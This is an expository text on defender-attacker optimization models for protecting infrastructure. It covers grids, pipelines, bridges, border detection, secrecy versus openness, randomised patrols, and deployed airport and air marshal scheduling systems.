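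### Why patching the last attack is a poor rule

Many planners would stop at round 2. They would find the worst attack, protect everything it hits, and spend any remaining budget as well as they can. Brown and colleagues tested this rule in 2006 on a hypothetical power grid with 48 buses and 69 lines. The attacker could cut four lines and the defender could harden eight. To keep the example simple, Brown and colleagues let the attacker hit only lines, held demand constant, and priced unmet demand at $1,000 per megawatt-hour.

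| Defence | Lines the attacker then cuts | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | A18, A21, A23, A26 | $915,023 |
| The best eight lines | A11, A12-1, B11, B12-1 | $421,028 |
| The four lines of the first attack, then the best four others | A12-1, B18, B23, B26 | $538,192 |

Patching first costs almost 28% more than the optimal defence but still achieves about three-quarters of the possible saving. Brown and colleagues expect the difference to be larger in practice, because their software placed the other four protections optimally, which a planner who patches by rule of thumb is unlikely to do. The 28% comes from a single test on an invented grid, so it may not be typical.

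The optimal defence hardens only two of the four lines in the original attack, A18 and A23. The attacker then leaves A21 and A26 alone, although both are still exposed, because cutting them was part of the worst attack only in combination with cutting the other two. Protecting them as well would use money that could protect the places the attacker would hit next.

The same thing happened on the anonymous power system in the tutorial, where ten attackers would hit three substations. Protecting one of the three made the attackers switch to four different substations. The best pair of substations to protect included one from each attack.

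The loop also patches at first, as it did in round 2 of the pipe example. But it treats each attack as a constraint on the whole defence, so in round 3 the planner could give up E to protect A. An organization that has already spent the money on E can't do this, so depending on the order in which it discovers its weaknesses, it can end up with a worse defence than its budget could have bought.

For this reason, the best defence for a small budget may not be a good first step towards the best defence for a larger one. The 2011 paper by Alderson and colleagues shows this with the seven bridges of Königsberg, lettered a to g. In their example, 7,600 people cross the city on a busy morning, with an average journey of 37.6 minutes, and an attacker can destroy two bridges.

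| Bridges hardened | Best choice | Average journey after the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 82.1 minutes |
| 1 | c | 75.9 minutes |
| 2 | b, d | 65.3 minutes |
| 3 | b, c, d | 58.9 minutes |
| 4 | b, c, f, g | 55.0 minutes |

Bridge c is the best single bridge to harden, but it isn't in the best pair, so the defender can't choose bridges from a ranked list. The attacker could have done so here, because the worst single attack is on c and the worst double attack is on c and d. The loop found the four defences after solving 3, 5, 7 and 12 attack problems, compared with 7, 21, 35 and 35 for full enumeration.

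Hardening may also be the wrong kind of defence. Alderson and colleagues tried adding a new bridge that nobody could destroy. With the new bridge and one of the old ones hardened, the average journey after the worst double attack was 53.5 minutes, slightly better than with four hardened bridges and no new one. They didn't price the options, so the result doesn't show that a city should build a new bridge.

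A planner can also use the model to evaluate a decision that someone else has already made. If a mayor insists on protecting the Golden Gate Bridge because it is a national icon, the planner can fix that choice, solve for the rest of the defence, and report how much resilience the city gives up.

### Reading the Soviet rail curves

The defender's and attacker's budgets are often not fixed in advance, so analysts solve the model for many combinations of the two. For the Soviet railway, the tutorial by Alderson and colleagues compares the resilience curve of the undefended network with the curves for the network with two, four and six hardened sections of track.

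Hardening adds no capacity, so every curve starts at the same 163,000 tons. The vertical distance between two curves shows how much more traffic survives an attack of a given size with the extra protection. With four attacks, for example, six hardened sections raise the surviving traffic from about 50,000 tons to just over 80,000. That is roughly 5,000 tons per section, which Alderson and colleagues would call a crude return on investment.

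The horizontal distance shows how many more attacks it takes to do the same damage. With two hardened sections, the attacker needs ten attacks to stop all traffic instead of seven. With six hardened sections, about a fifth of the capacity survives ten attacks, wherever the attacker strikes. A general might find this easier to use than a list of critical track sections, because it shows how much the answer depends on assumptions about the enemy.

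Charts of this kind can mislead if the analyst chooses a new defence for every point. In the pipe example, the best results with one hardened pipe are 5 units after one cut and 2 units after two. No single defence would produce a curve through both points, because the first result requires hardening A and the second requires hardening D. A planner who has to commit before learning the attacker's budget should compare curves that each hold one defence fixed.

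### How large a system exact methods can handle

Javier Salmerón, who co-authored the 48-bus test, later solved some large, realistic grid problems with his colleagues, but according to the 2011 paper by Alderson and colleagues, their description of the method lacked details. *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (2025) reported finding optimal protections within one second for test grids of up to 120 buses and 154 branches. These grids are far smaller than the section of the US grid, with about 5,000 lines, on which the Monterey group had computed attacks in 2005.

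Problems with a simpler operator can be much larger. Leitner, Ljubić and colleagues (2021), in *An Exact Method for Fortification Games*, worked on road networks in which the operator only wants the shortest route between two points. The attacker adds a long delay to a few roads, and the defender can make some roads immune beforehand. The method also collects attacks in a list, but each attack $\hat{x}$ adds a constraint on the defence alone:

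$$z \ge \Phi(\hat{x}) - \textstyle\sum_i d_i\, \hat{x}_i\, w_i.$$

Φ($\hat{x}$) is the operator's cost after the attack if the planner hardens nothing, and $d_i$ is the extra cost of using component i after the attacker hits it. Hardening a component that the attack hits saves at most $d_i$, so the right-hand side never overstates the loss. The planner no longer needs a separate operating plan for every attack, and the constraint remains valid when the operator also makes yes-or-no decisions.

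Leitner and colleagues solved 159 of 162 road problems with a time limit of four hours per problem. The table shows average running times for the smallest and largest budgets they tried, with nine problems in each group.

| Road network | Junctions | One-way links | 3 hardened, 3 attacked | 7 hardened, 5 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC | 9,559 | 39,377 | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
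| Rhode Island | 53,658 | 192,084 | 1.5 minutes | 26 minutes |
| New Jersey | 330,386 | 1,202,458 | 14 minutes | 2.8 hours (7 of 9 solved) |

Lozano and Smith's earlier method (2017), which samples the operator's possible responses, solved 156 of the same problems. It was usually slower, but in the hardest New Jersey group it solved eight of nine problems in an average of about 65 minutes. *Modeling and solving cascading failures across interdependent infrastructure systems* (2024) describes a third approach, which searches the defence plans without listing them all and applies an existing two-level method to each plan it examines.

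The number of components is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to solve. Leitner and colleagues also tested a packing problem, in which the operator chooses the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit after the attacker has removed some. In one set of 100 such problems, each with only 35 to 55 items, five remained unsolved after an hour. The packing problem is hard even without an attacker, whereas finding a shortest route is quick even on a huge map. Running times also rise steeply with the budgets, as the New Jersey results show.

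The published tests probably also make planning look easier than it is. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2024) notes that researchers generally give every protection and every attack the same cost, probably because this makes test problems simpler to design. Real planners have to choose between protections with different costs, such as a fence and a spare transformer. The three-level form is nevertheless spreading beyond grids and roads, for instance in *A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* (2026).

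### When two levels are enough

A planner can leave out the operator if nothing the operator does after the attack would change the loss. The two-level defender-attacker form is then enough, and it is often much easier to solve. The damage at one of the three underground stations doesn't depend on what happens at the others. If the attacker has two teams, guarding the station worth 10 leaves a loss of 8 + 5 = 13, while guarding the one worth 8 leaves 15. When losses add up like this and every guard costs the same, the planner should rank the stations by value and guard the most valuable first.

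The border model for Yuma is more complicated, because the infiltrator chooses a whole route. The infiltrator has some probability of crossing each stretch of the route unnoticed. Brown and colleagues assume that detection on one stretch is independent of detection on the others, so the probability for the whole route is the product of the probabilities for its stretches. Two stretches with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes the infiltrator's problem a shortest-path problem. That problem has a usable dual, so the planner can combine the planner's and infiltrator's problems into one program.

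In the model, the chance of detecting the infiltrator was 0.04 without improvements. Adding two checkpoints, an observation post, two road patrols, a helicopter and sensors on up to 15 road segments, all visible to the infiltrator, raised it to 0.11. Brown and colleagues consider the absolute figures questionable but the comparison plausible.

A planner who uses the two-level form when the operator matters can choose the wrong defence. Suppose the planner gives each of the five pipes a fixed value equal to the flow lost when the attacker cuts it alone, which is 6 for A, 5 each for D and E, and 2 each for B and C. The attacker has two cuts, and the planner can harden one pipe. Hardening D appears to leave a loss of 11, from A and E, and hardening A appears to leave a loss of 10, from D and E. So the planner hardens A, the attacker then cuts D and E, and no oil gets through.

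## Deciding what the attacker and the defender know

In every example so far, the attacker knew the capacity of each pipe, saw which pipes the planner had hardened, and could predict how the operator would respond. Few real saboteurs know that much. The operator was also unusually well informed, because they saw exactly what the attacker had damaged before deciding how to run the rest of the system.

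If the attacker knows less than the model assumes, the real loss will probably be smaller than the computed one, but it may be larger if the operator knows less than assumed.

### The case for a fully informed attacker

One reason to assume a fully informed attacker is that real attackers can find out a great deal. Brown and colleagues (2006) cite a claim in a captured al Qaeda training manual that public sources supply at least 80% of the information about an enemy. The researchers' own red teams often did better, but their members were trained officers advised by professors, so their success is better evidence of what a capable group could find out than of what a typical one would.

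The main argument doesn't depend on how much real attackers know. Take a fixed defence w, and let L(w, x) be the loss after attack x if the operator responds as well as possible. The worst-case loss is

$$V(w) = \max_{x \in X(w)} L(w, x).$$

An attacker with an old map, a mistake in their calculations or a grudge against one town still chooses a plan x′ from the attack set. Since V(w) is the largest loss that any plan in the set can cause, L(w, x′) can't exceed it. Suppose the planner in the five-pipe example has hardened pipes A and D, which guarantees that at least 5 units get through after any two strikes. An attacker who doesn't know this and strikes D and B wastes the strike on D, and 8 units get through.

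This proof covers ignorance, error and unusual aims, but it holds only if the attack set contains everything the attacker can do. If the planner hardens only D, 2 units survive any two cuts, but an attacker with a third cut can destroy A, B and C and stop all the oil. An attacker who blows up the junction stops all the oil with one strike, whichever pipes the planner has hardened. The simplified pipeline model in the 2006 paper assumes that nobody can attack the pumping stations, so its worst case doesn't cover them. Solving the model for several attack budgets protects against a wrong guess about the number of strikes, but not against a kind of attack missing from the set.

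The model must also measure the right loss. V(w) still limits the damage that attackers with different aims can do in the units the planner chose, but they may care about something else. If the model counts barrels delivered, cutting B looks minor because it reduces deliveries by only 2 units a day. It could still be the worst attack if B runs beside a river that supplies a city's drinking water. Brown and colleagues also treat business competitors and dissatisfied labour unions as attackers, who may target a company's market share or reputation. A company that measures only its shipping costs would get no useful limit on those losses.

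Finally, the loss can exceed V(w) if the operator responds worse than the model assumes. The most damaging attack may then be one that is mild in the model but that the operator handles badly.

### A sound guarantee can be a poor purchase

Even if all the premises hold, the defence with the smallest worst-case loss may be a poor use of money. Suppose the planner can harden one of the five pipes, and the attacker can make two cuts. A fully informed attacker sees the defence and finds the best attack against it. A careless attacker picks A and D from a list of the pipes ranked by capacity, without checking whether either is hardened.

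| Hardened pipe | Flow after an informed attack | Flow after a careless attack |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 |
| A | 0 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 4 |

A worst-case planner hardens D, which guarantees that at least 2 units get through. But against the careless attacker, 4 units get through, the same number as with no protection. Hardening A would have saved one more unit.

If the attacker is informed with probability p and careless otherwise, hardening D leaves an average of 4 − 2p units and hardening A leaves 5 − 5p. Hardening D is better on average only if p is greater than one third. The argument that the defender "can suffer no worse" doesn't help with this choice, because it is about different attackers against the same defence. A planner has to compare different defences, and the best one may depend on which attacker is more likely.

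### What the operator sees

The assumption that the operator sees the damage before responding gets less attention than the assumption about the attacker, but it can matter just as much.

Suppose an operator has 5 units to deliver and two separate routes that can each carry 5. The attacker can cut one route. If the operator sees which one, they send everything by the other, and all 5 units arrive. If they have to divide the shipment before they know which route will be cut, the attacker cuts whichever carries more, and only the smaller amount arrives. The operator then does best to send 2.5 units by each route, and 2.5 arrive.

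The same relationship holds in general. Let f(x, y) be the cost when the attacker chooses x and the operator chooses y, with the same plans available to each side in either order. Then

$$\max_{x}\ \min_{y}\ f(x,y)\ \le\ \min_{y}\ \max_{x}\ f(x,y).$$

On the left, the operator responds to the attack, as in an attacker-defender model. On the right, the operator commits first and the attacker responds. The inequality holds because, for any attack $x_0$ and any operating plan $y_0$, the operator's best response to $x_0$ gives a value of at most $f(x_0, y_0)$, and the worst attack on $y_0$ gives a value of at least $f(x_0, y_0)$. So the largest value the attacker can achieve on the left is at most the smallest value the operator can achieve on the right. If $f$ counts undelivered units in the two-route example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.5.

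Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Stiller (2013), in *Robust and Adaptive Network Flows*, studied both orders for networks in which links or junctions fail. In their robust model the operator fixes the flow before the failures, and in their adaptive model the operator adjusts it afterward. The adaptive model gives less conservative solutions. They proved, however, that its maximum-flow problem is NP-hard, while the robust version can be solved efficiently.

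Seeing the damage helps only if the operator can act on it. Ghosh and Jaillet (2019) say in *An Iterative Security Game for Computing Robust and Adaptive Network Flows* that the adaptive model doesn't let the operator send more over any link than the original plan did. In the two-route example, that rule would limit guaranteed delivery to 2.5 even if the operator saw the cut at once. Their own model lets the operator divert flow into spare capacity on neighbouring links, which would restore delivery to 5.

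An attacker may also be able to hide the damage. Ghosh and Jaillet cite reports of people tampering with the traffic sensors that operators use to monitor road networks. Damage can also be partly hidden. *Robust Network Enhancement* (Rezaei and Wei, 2026) describes a model by Azizi and Seifi in which the operator knows which links the attacker has hit but not how badly.

In practice, operators often discover hidden damage after a delay. Suppose the two routes must deliver 5 units a day for ten days, and the attacker secretly cuts one on the first day. An operator who splits each day's shipment equally until discovering the cut after four days delivers 4 × 2.5 + 6 × 5 = 40 units. The total would be 50 with immediate discovery and 25 with none. Each day of faster detection therefore adds 2.5 units, but inspection has no value in the standard model, which assumes that the operator already sees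 everything.

It can undervalue hardening for the same reason. Hardening one of the two routes gains nothing if the operator sees the cut, because all 5 units arrive anyway. But an operator who can't see the cut can send everything along the hardened route, which gains 2.5 units a day.

### Hidden measures at Yuma

The border model for Yuma shows how much a defender might gain by hiding new measures from the attacker. Brown and colleagues computed four scenarios. In three of them, the infiltrator either faces no new measures or sees all of them before choosing a route. In the fourth, the infiltrator sees none of the new measures.

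| New security measures | Visible to the infiltrator? | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.04 |
| The visible plan described earlier, but with only one checkpoint | yes | 0.07 |
| The full visible plan, with two checkpoints | yes | 0.11 |
| One sensor field and two surprise roadblocks | no | 0.6 |

Without new measures, the infiltrator's best route goes through downtown Yuma and leaves the city to the northeast. The hidden plan puts the sensors and roadblocks on that route, and the infiltrator runs into them because he chooses as though nothing had changed. With the visible plans, the infiltrator can look for a way around each new obstacle, so even a lot of equipment adds only a few percentage points.

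Unlike the 0.11, which is guaranteed, the 0.6 therefore holds only while the infiltrator still believes that the downtown route is the safest. Brown and colleagues warn that the two sides will play this game many times and that the infiltrator will eventually catch on.

They don't estimate how long that would take, although the choice between the plans depends on it. Suppose, cautiously, that infiltrators who know about the hidden measures find another route on which the chance of detection is again only 0.04. If the secret holds for a share s of all crossings, the average chance of detection is 0.6s + 0.04(1 − s), which exceeds 0.11 when s is more than one eighth. So the hidden plan could do better on average even if most infiltrators knew about it, but the informed ones would face almost no additional risk. A planner worried about one well-prepared terrorist should prefer the visible plan,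 while a planner who wants to catch as many smugglers as possible might reasonably choose the hidden one.

### When the two sides have different information

The infiltrator at Yuma is wrong about the defences, but in other models the attacker is wrong about the system itself. Bailey and Bayrak (2008), in *Shortest Path Network Interdiction with Asymmetric Information*, studied an evader who wants the shortest route through a network and an interdictor who can lengthen some of its links. The two have different information about the network.

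Suppose the interdictor is the police and the evader is a smuggler. Let $c_i$ be the true length of road i, $\hat{c}_i$ the length the smuggler believes it has, and $d_i$ the delay that a police patrol adds. If the police know both sets of lengths, their problem is

$$\max_{w \in W}\ \sum_i (c_i + d_i w_i)\, x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \in \arg\min_{x' \in X}\ \sum_i (\hat{c}_i + d_i w_i)\, x'_i.$$

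Here w denotes which roads the police patrol, and X is the set of possible routes. The smuggler chooses a route x using the believed road lengths but has to travel the true ones. The two sides are no longer trying to move the same quantity in opposite directions, so ties between routes can matter again.

For example, a smuggler can take one of three roads, and the police can add a delay of 5 to one of them.

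| Road | True length | Length the smuggler believes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 20 | 14 |

The police would patrol road 1 if the smuggler knew the true lengths, and the smuggler would then take road 2, with a length of 12. The police do better to patrol road 2 when the smuggler is mistaken. The smuggler then believes the three roads have lengths of 15, 17 and 14, and so takes road 3, whose true length is 20.

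This gain depends on the police being right about the smuggler's mistake. If the smuggler knows the true lengths, a patrol on road 2 leaves road 1 open, and the journey takes only 10. Patrolling road 1 would have guaranteed 12. The police should therefore take the gamble only if they think the smuggler is more than 20% likely to be mistaken and their goal is to maximize the average journey.

In Bailey and Bayrak's computational tests, using the asymmetry gave the interdictor better results than the ordinary model. Sullivan, Morton and colleagues (2014), in *Securing a border under asymmetric information*, applied the same idea to sensors meant to detect smuggled nuclear material at border crossings. They assumed that the interdictor's view of the system differs from the smuggler's and is probably more accurate. A customs service may well know its own detectors better than a smuggler does,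 but it has less reason to be confident about what the smuggler believes.

A planner can also guard against overconfidence by giving the two sides different assumptions. In *Shortest Path Network Interdiction with Asymmetric Uncertainty* (2022), the evader assumes the standard values for the network are correct, while the interdictor allows for errors in them and for sensors that are less effective than expected. This keeps the interdictor from choosing an obvious plan that succeeds only if a few key measures work as planned.

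An attacker's mistakes may not last, especially if the attacker can learn from data. *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) studies an evader who predicts the length of each link with a machine-learning model. Such a model can be trained to minimize its prediction errors, or to minimize the extra length those errors add to the evader's chosen routes, which is called decision-focused learning. Decision-focused learning usually works better for finding routes, but Hartmann and Naghizadeh found that it often did worse when there was an interdictor.

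This can happen with the three roads. Suppose training leads the smuggler to believe that their lengths are 10, 19 and 18. The smuggler correctly chooses road 1 when there are no patrols, so decision-focused training does not correct the errors. If the police then add a delay of 5 to road 1, the smuggler stays on it and travels 15, although road 2 would have taken 12.

Hartmann and Naghizadeh addressed this by training the model on networks that already included interdictions. In tests on artificial grids and a real transport network, this restored the advantage of decision-focused learning. Random interdictions worked about as well as carefully chosen ones on small networks, but on large networks with few interdictions, random ones were likely to miss the important links. The interdictor in these tests knew the true lengths and could reconstruct the evader's model, so a real defender would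 probably exploit the model's errors less successfully.

### Learning from repeated encounters

Either side can also learn by watching the other. *Sequential Interdiction with Incomplete Information and Learning*, by Borrero, Prokopyev and Sauré, studies a leader who starts with only partial knowledge of the follower's options and costs, while the follower knows everything. In each round, the leader uses their resources, watches what the follower does, and updates their knowledge. The leader always chooses the action that looks most damaging at that moment, assuming any uncertain costs are as bad for the follower as they could be.

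Suppose the police can close one of the three roads completely each night, and at first they know only about roads 1 and 3. They close road 1 and expect the smuggler to travel 20, but the smuggler takes road 2 and travels 12. The police learn that road 2 exists and how long it is. The next night they close road 1 again, and the smuggler travels 12, as they now expect. They then know that no other closure would do better.

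The method works because the best result a fully informed leader could obtain is always at least the follower's actual cost and at most the cost the leader predicted. If the actual and predicted costs match, the leader has found an optimal action. If they differ, the leader must have learned something new, provided it can see what the follower did in enough detail. Borrero and colleagues proved that, with observations this detailed, the leader needs at most as many rounds to match a fully informed leader as there are activities available to the follower. Their earlier paper, *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information*, covered the special case of an evader who takes the shortest route.

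The leader in this model could also be an attacker who repeatedly strikes a network and watches how its operator responds. A planner who relies on such an attacker's ignorance would be safe for only a limited number of attacks. But the proof assumes that the follower always makes the best immediate response, so the limit on learning time doesn't apply if the follower can mislead the leader. A patient smuggler might take a longer road for several nights to keep a better one secret, and an operator might leave spare capacity unused for the same reason.

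In *An Evolving Asymmetric Game for Modeling Interdictor-Smuggler Problems*, Allain (2016) simulated a contest in which both sides had private information and adapted. The interdictor could use visible sensors, hidden sensors or a mixture. When there were few sensors relative to smuggling routes, visible sensors worked best, mainly because they deterred smugglers. With more sensors, a mixture worked better, and the visible sensors drove smugglers towards the hidden ones. This qualifies the Yuma result, in which a few hidden measures looked far better than many visible ones against an infiltrator who hadn't yet learned about the hidden ones.

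Allain also found that the amount of material the interdictor seized was a poor guide to the amount that got through, and gave almost no information about it when deterrence was strong. An interdictor who judged visible sensors by their seizures might therefore remove them when they were deterring the most smuggling. Allain used two invented networks and simple rules for how each side adapted, so the results don't show how many hidden sensors a real border needs.

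### When to count on secrecy

Brown and colleagues point out that if the planner hides the location of a defensive asset, an attacker may waste an attack on a target that is almost invulnerable. But it is hard to judge how long this advantage will last.

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, starts from the difference between a first attack and a repeated one. A pit covered with leaves may stop the first trespasser on a path, but a trespasser who survives will avoid it next time and can tell others where it is. A hidden camera stays useful for longer because an intruder may never notice it. The defender loses this advantage by revealing the camera, for instance by publishing its pictures.

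The defender can also make a repeated attack resemble a first one. If the owner fills in some pits and digs new ones between attacks, an old map is no longer reliable. This is close to a randomised defence, which can still work when the attacker knows the probability of each layout but not which one was chosen.

Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post about Swire's later work, summarizes his view that secrecy helps little when an attacker can easily probe a system to learn how it works. Secrecy makes more sense when probing is impossible, difficult or pointless, but it also keeps outsiders from testing the defence. Swire argues that repeated testing is one reason openness often improves computer security, and that government agencies have an incentive to keep more secret than they should.

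A reasonable working rule is to choose a defence first by assuming the attacker sees all of it, and to base any guarantee only on that calculation. The planner can then count hidden measures as extra protection while attackers can't easily discover them, learn about them from earlier attacks or hear about them from one another. The planner can count them for longer by moving them faster than attackers can locate them.

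When hidden and visible measures are paid for from the same budget, the planner should also calculate how much protection would be lost if the attacker learned about the hidden ones. At Yuma, spending everything on the hidden plan could leave an infiltrator who knew about it with a detection risk of about 0.04, compared with 0.11 under the best visible plan. A planner who can't accept that difference should pay for the visible measures first.

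## Deciding whether to randomise the defence

Hidden measures like those at Yuma lose their value once infiltrators learn about them. With a randomised defence, the planner picks each day's plan at random from several, and only that day's choice has to stay secret. The attacker may know every plan and the odds of each. The planner can therefore keep assuming a well-informed attacker and still gain something from the attacker's uncertainty.

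### Two targets and one guard

Suppose a city has two targets, worth 3 and 2, and a single guard who makes whichever target he covers immune. An attacker can strike one target. If the guard's position is fixed, the city does best to cover the first target and lose 2 at the second. If the city covers the first target with probability p, and otherwise covers the second, its expected loss is 3(1 − p) when the attacker strikes the first target and 2p when the attacker strikes the second.

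| Guard's schedule | Expected loss at the first target | Expected loss at the second target | Loss if the attacker knows the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the first | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always at the second | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Coin toss | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| First with probability 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The best value of p is 0.6, because the attacker then does 1.2 of damage on average at either target. If p were higher, the attacker would choose the second target and do more damage on average, and if p were lower, the attacker would choose the first and also do more. The coin toss is also unpredictable, but it ignores the difference in value between the targets, so it reduces the average damage by less.

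### The linear program

The same idea works for any number of plans and targets. Let L(w, t) be the loss when the attacker strikes target t and the planner has drawn plan w, and let $p_w$ be the probability of drawing w. If the attacker wants to maximize the planner's loss, so that the game is zero-sum, the best odds solve

$$\min_{p,\,z}\ z \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \ge \sum_{w \in W} p_w\, L(w,t)\ \text{ for every target } t, \qquad \sum_{w \in W} p_w = 1, \qquad p_w \ge 0.$$

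Each constraint makes z at least as large as the expected loss at one target, so the smallest possible z is the expected loss from the attacker's best choice. Because the probabilities are continuous, this is an ordinary linear program. But it has one variable for every plan, and the number of plans grows quickly.

A shorter version is enough when each guard covers one target, any guard can go anywhere, and the loss depends only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a guard is there. With m guards, and with $v_t$ as the loss at an unguarded target, the planner needs to choose only the probability $c_t$ that a guard covers each target:

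$$\min_{c,\,z}\ z \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \ge v_t (1 - c_t), \qquad \sum_t c_t \le m, \qquad 0 \le c_t \le 1.$$

The three underground stations are worth 10, 8 and 5, so a security team fixed at the most valuable one leaves a loss of 8. The program assigns the team to the stations with probabilities of about 0.53, 0.41 and 0.06, which lowers the expected loss to 4.7 whichever station is attacked. The least valuable station gets the team about one day in 17. If the team never went there, the attacker would strike that station and do 5 of damage.

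The planner then has to turn these probabilities into schedules. Suppose the police can staff two of three checkpoints, A, B and C, and choose A and B with probability 0.7, A and C with probability 0.15, and B and C with probability 0.15. A and B are each staffed 85% of the time, and C 30%. If guards have to follow fixed routes or shifts, some sets of probabilities may be impossible to schedule, and the planner has to go back to the longer program.

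The problem is harder when an attacker can strike several linked targets, because even finding the attacker's best response can be NP-hard. For one network problem of this kind, *Randomized Max-Vertex-Coverage Interdiction under Matroid Constraints* (Wang and Wang, 2026) gives an efficient method for randomising the defence that keeps the expected loss to at most twice the smallest possible.

### When the two sides value targets differently

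A terrorist may care more about publicity than about the damage the city is trying to limit. The planner then needs a second table of numbers, G(w, t), for the attacker's gain, and a way to predict the target the attacker will choose. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, do this by adding a yes-or-no variable $q_t$ for each target. In the notation used here, their program for one attacker is

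$$\min_{p,\,q,\,a}\ \sum_w \sum_t p_w\, q_t\, L(w,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le a - \sum_w p_w\, G(w,t) \le M(1 - q_t)\ \text{ for every } t,$$
$$\sum_w p_w = 1, \qquad \sum_t q_t = 1, \qquad p_w \ge 0, \qquad q_t \in \{0,1\}.$$

M is a large number. The left-hand inequality makes a at least as large as the attacker's expected gain from any target. The right-hand one matters only for the target with $q_t = 1$, where it forces the gain to equal a, so the attacker can choose only a target that maximises their expected gain. The objective contains products of two unknowns, but replacing each product with a new variable turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program. If there are several types of attacker, such as smugglers and terrorists, each gets its own q and a, and the planner weights each type by its probability.

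In the two-target example, suppose the attacker gains 1 from striking the first target unguarded and 4 from the second, while the city still loses 3 at the first or 2 at the second. The city's best plan is now to guard the first target with probability 0.2. The attacker then expects to gain 0.8 at either target, but the city expects to lose 2.4 at the first and 0.4 at the second, so the result depends on how the attacker breaks the tie. Researchers usually assume that the attacker breaks it in the defender's favour. An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013), in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, give the standard justification, which is that the defender can often adjust the odds slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers the target the defender wants. Here, guarding the first target with probability 0.21 does this, and the city then expects to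 lose 0.42.

That is much less than 1.2, but the city has to be right about what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible would strike the first target, and the city's expected loss would be almost 2.4. The 60–40 schedule limits the expected loss to 1.2 whatever the attacker wants, so the city should abandon the schedule only if it is more than about 60% sure that the attacker has the unusual preferences.

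### How much worse a fixed plan can be

In the two-target example, the fixed plan leads to 1.67 times as much loss as the randomised one. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, worked out how large this ratio can get when an interdictor removes k links from a network to limit the flow through it.

Suppose the interdictor is the police and the flow is contraband. If the police use a fixed plan, the smugglers see which roads are closed and send as much as they can along the others. If the police randomise, the smugglers know the odds but have to assign their loads to roads before they learn which roads are closed. They can redirect loads afterwards, but no road can then carry more than they had assigned to it. Let $Z_{\text{fixed}}$ be the amount that gets through the best fixed plan, and $Z_{\text{random}}$ the expected amount that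 gets through the best randomised one. The theorem is

$$Z_{\text{fixed}} \le (k+1)\, Z_{\text{random}}.$$

The bound is tight, meaning that no smaller factor would hold for every network. One of the paper's examples shows why. Many footpaths lead from the border to a town, and each can carry one load. From the town, k + 1 highways lead to the city, and each can carry any amount. Suppose there are 100 footpaths and three highways, and the police can close two links.

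A fixed closure of two highways achieves nothing, because the smugglers send everything along the third. The best fixed plan is therefore to close two footpaths, which lets 98 loads through. But if the police choose two of the three highways at random to close, the smugglers have to divide their 100 loads without knowing which highway will stay open. However they divide them, about 33 loads get through on average. The best fixed plan thus lets through 2.94 times as many loads as the random one, and this ratio approaches 3 as the number of footpaths grows.

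The proof compares both plans with a third quantity, B. Suppose the smugglers send a total flow F and put no more than θ on any link. Removing k links stops at most kθ, so at least F − kθ gets through whichever links the police draw. Let B be the largest value of F − kθ that the smugglers can achieve. Then $Z_{\text{random}}$ is at least B, and the remaining step is to show that some fixed plan lets through no more than (k + 1)B.

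At the best choice of θ, raising the limit slightly wouldn't help the smugglers, so some bottleneck must have fewer than k links that could carry more than θ. If the police remove those links, the rest of the bottleneck lets through at most F, so $Z_{\text{fixed}}$ is at most F. If B is at least F/(k + 1), this proves the theorem.

If B is smaller than that, θ must be larger than F/(k + 1). Lowering the limit slightly wouldn't help the smugglers either, so some bottleneck has at least k links that carry θ each. It can't have k + 1 such links, because together they would carry more than F. The police can therefore remove those k links and leave F − kθ, which is B. In this case a fixed plan does as well as any randomised one.

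Randomising may therefore gain nothing, and the factor k + 1 is only an upper limit on the gain. Bertsimas and colleagues also proved that a randomising interdictor does exactly as well as one who sees the planned flow before choosing which links to remove. In the example, smugglers who had to show their plan first would put a third of the loads on each highway, and the police would then close any two.

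### Airports, flights and harbours

Researchers at the University of Southern California and their partners have built several systems that choose real security schedules at random. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using one of these, ARMOR, in August 2007 to place vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and three months later to assign dog teams to the eight terminals. The largest game for the dog teams had 784 possible plans.

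Pita and colleagues used simulations to compare ARMOR's weighted odds with equal odds. On one Friday, three dog teams with weighted odds scored 1.37, and six teams with equal odds scored −1.47. But ARMOR chooses its odds to maximize this score, so with equal numbers of teams it can't do worse than equal odds. The size of the advantage is more informative, though it depends on the values that the designers and police gave each target.

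The field evidence is weaker. The checkpoint schedule varied from week to week, with one checkpoint's share rising from less than 5% to almost 24%. The police told the designers that they had previously alternated checkpoints, a pattern an observer could have learned to predict. They also made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport, and senior officers praised the system. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a controlled experiment. The arrests don't show whether the old schedule would have caught fewer people, or whether anyone gave up planning an attack.

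The Federal Air Marshal Service has far too few marshals to cover every flight. *IRIS* (Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, 2009) describes a program that schedules them by the same principle, which the service began piloting in October 2009 after an internal review. Most of the independent evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, but it concerns the service's general approach rather than the software. GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that an outside institute found the overall approach reasonable and recommended that the service choose flights less predictably, but the institute's assessment predates the pilot. In 2016, GAO found that the service based its deployments partly on risk and could take better account of it. That finding supports the case for weighted odds but doesn't show whether IRIS improved the service's deployments.

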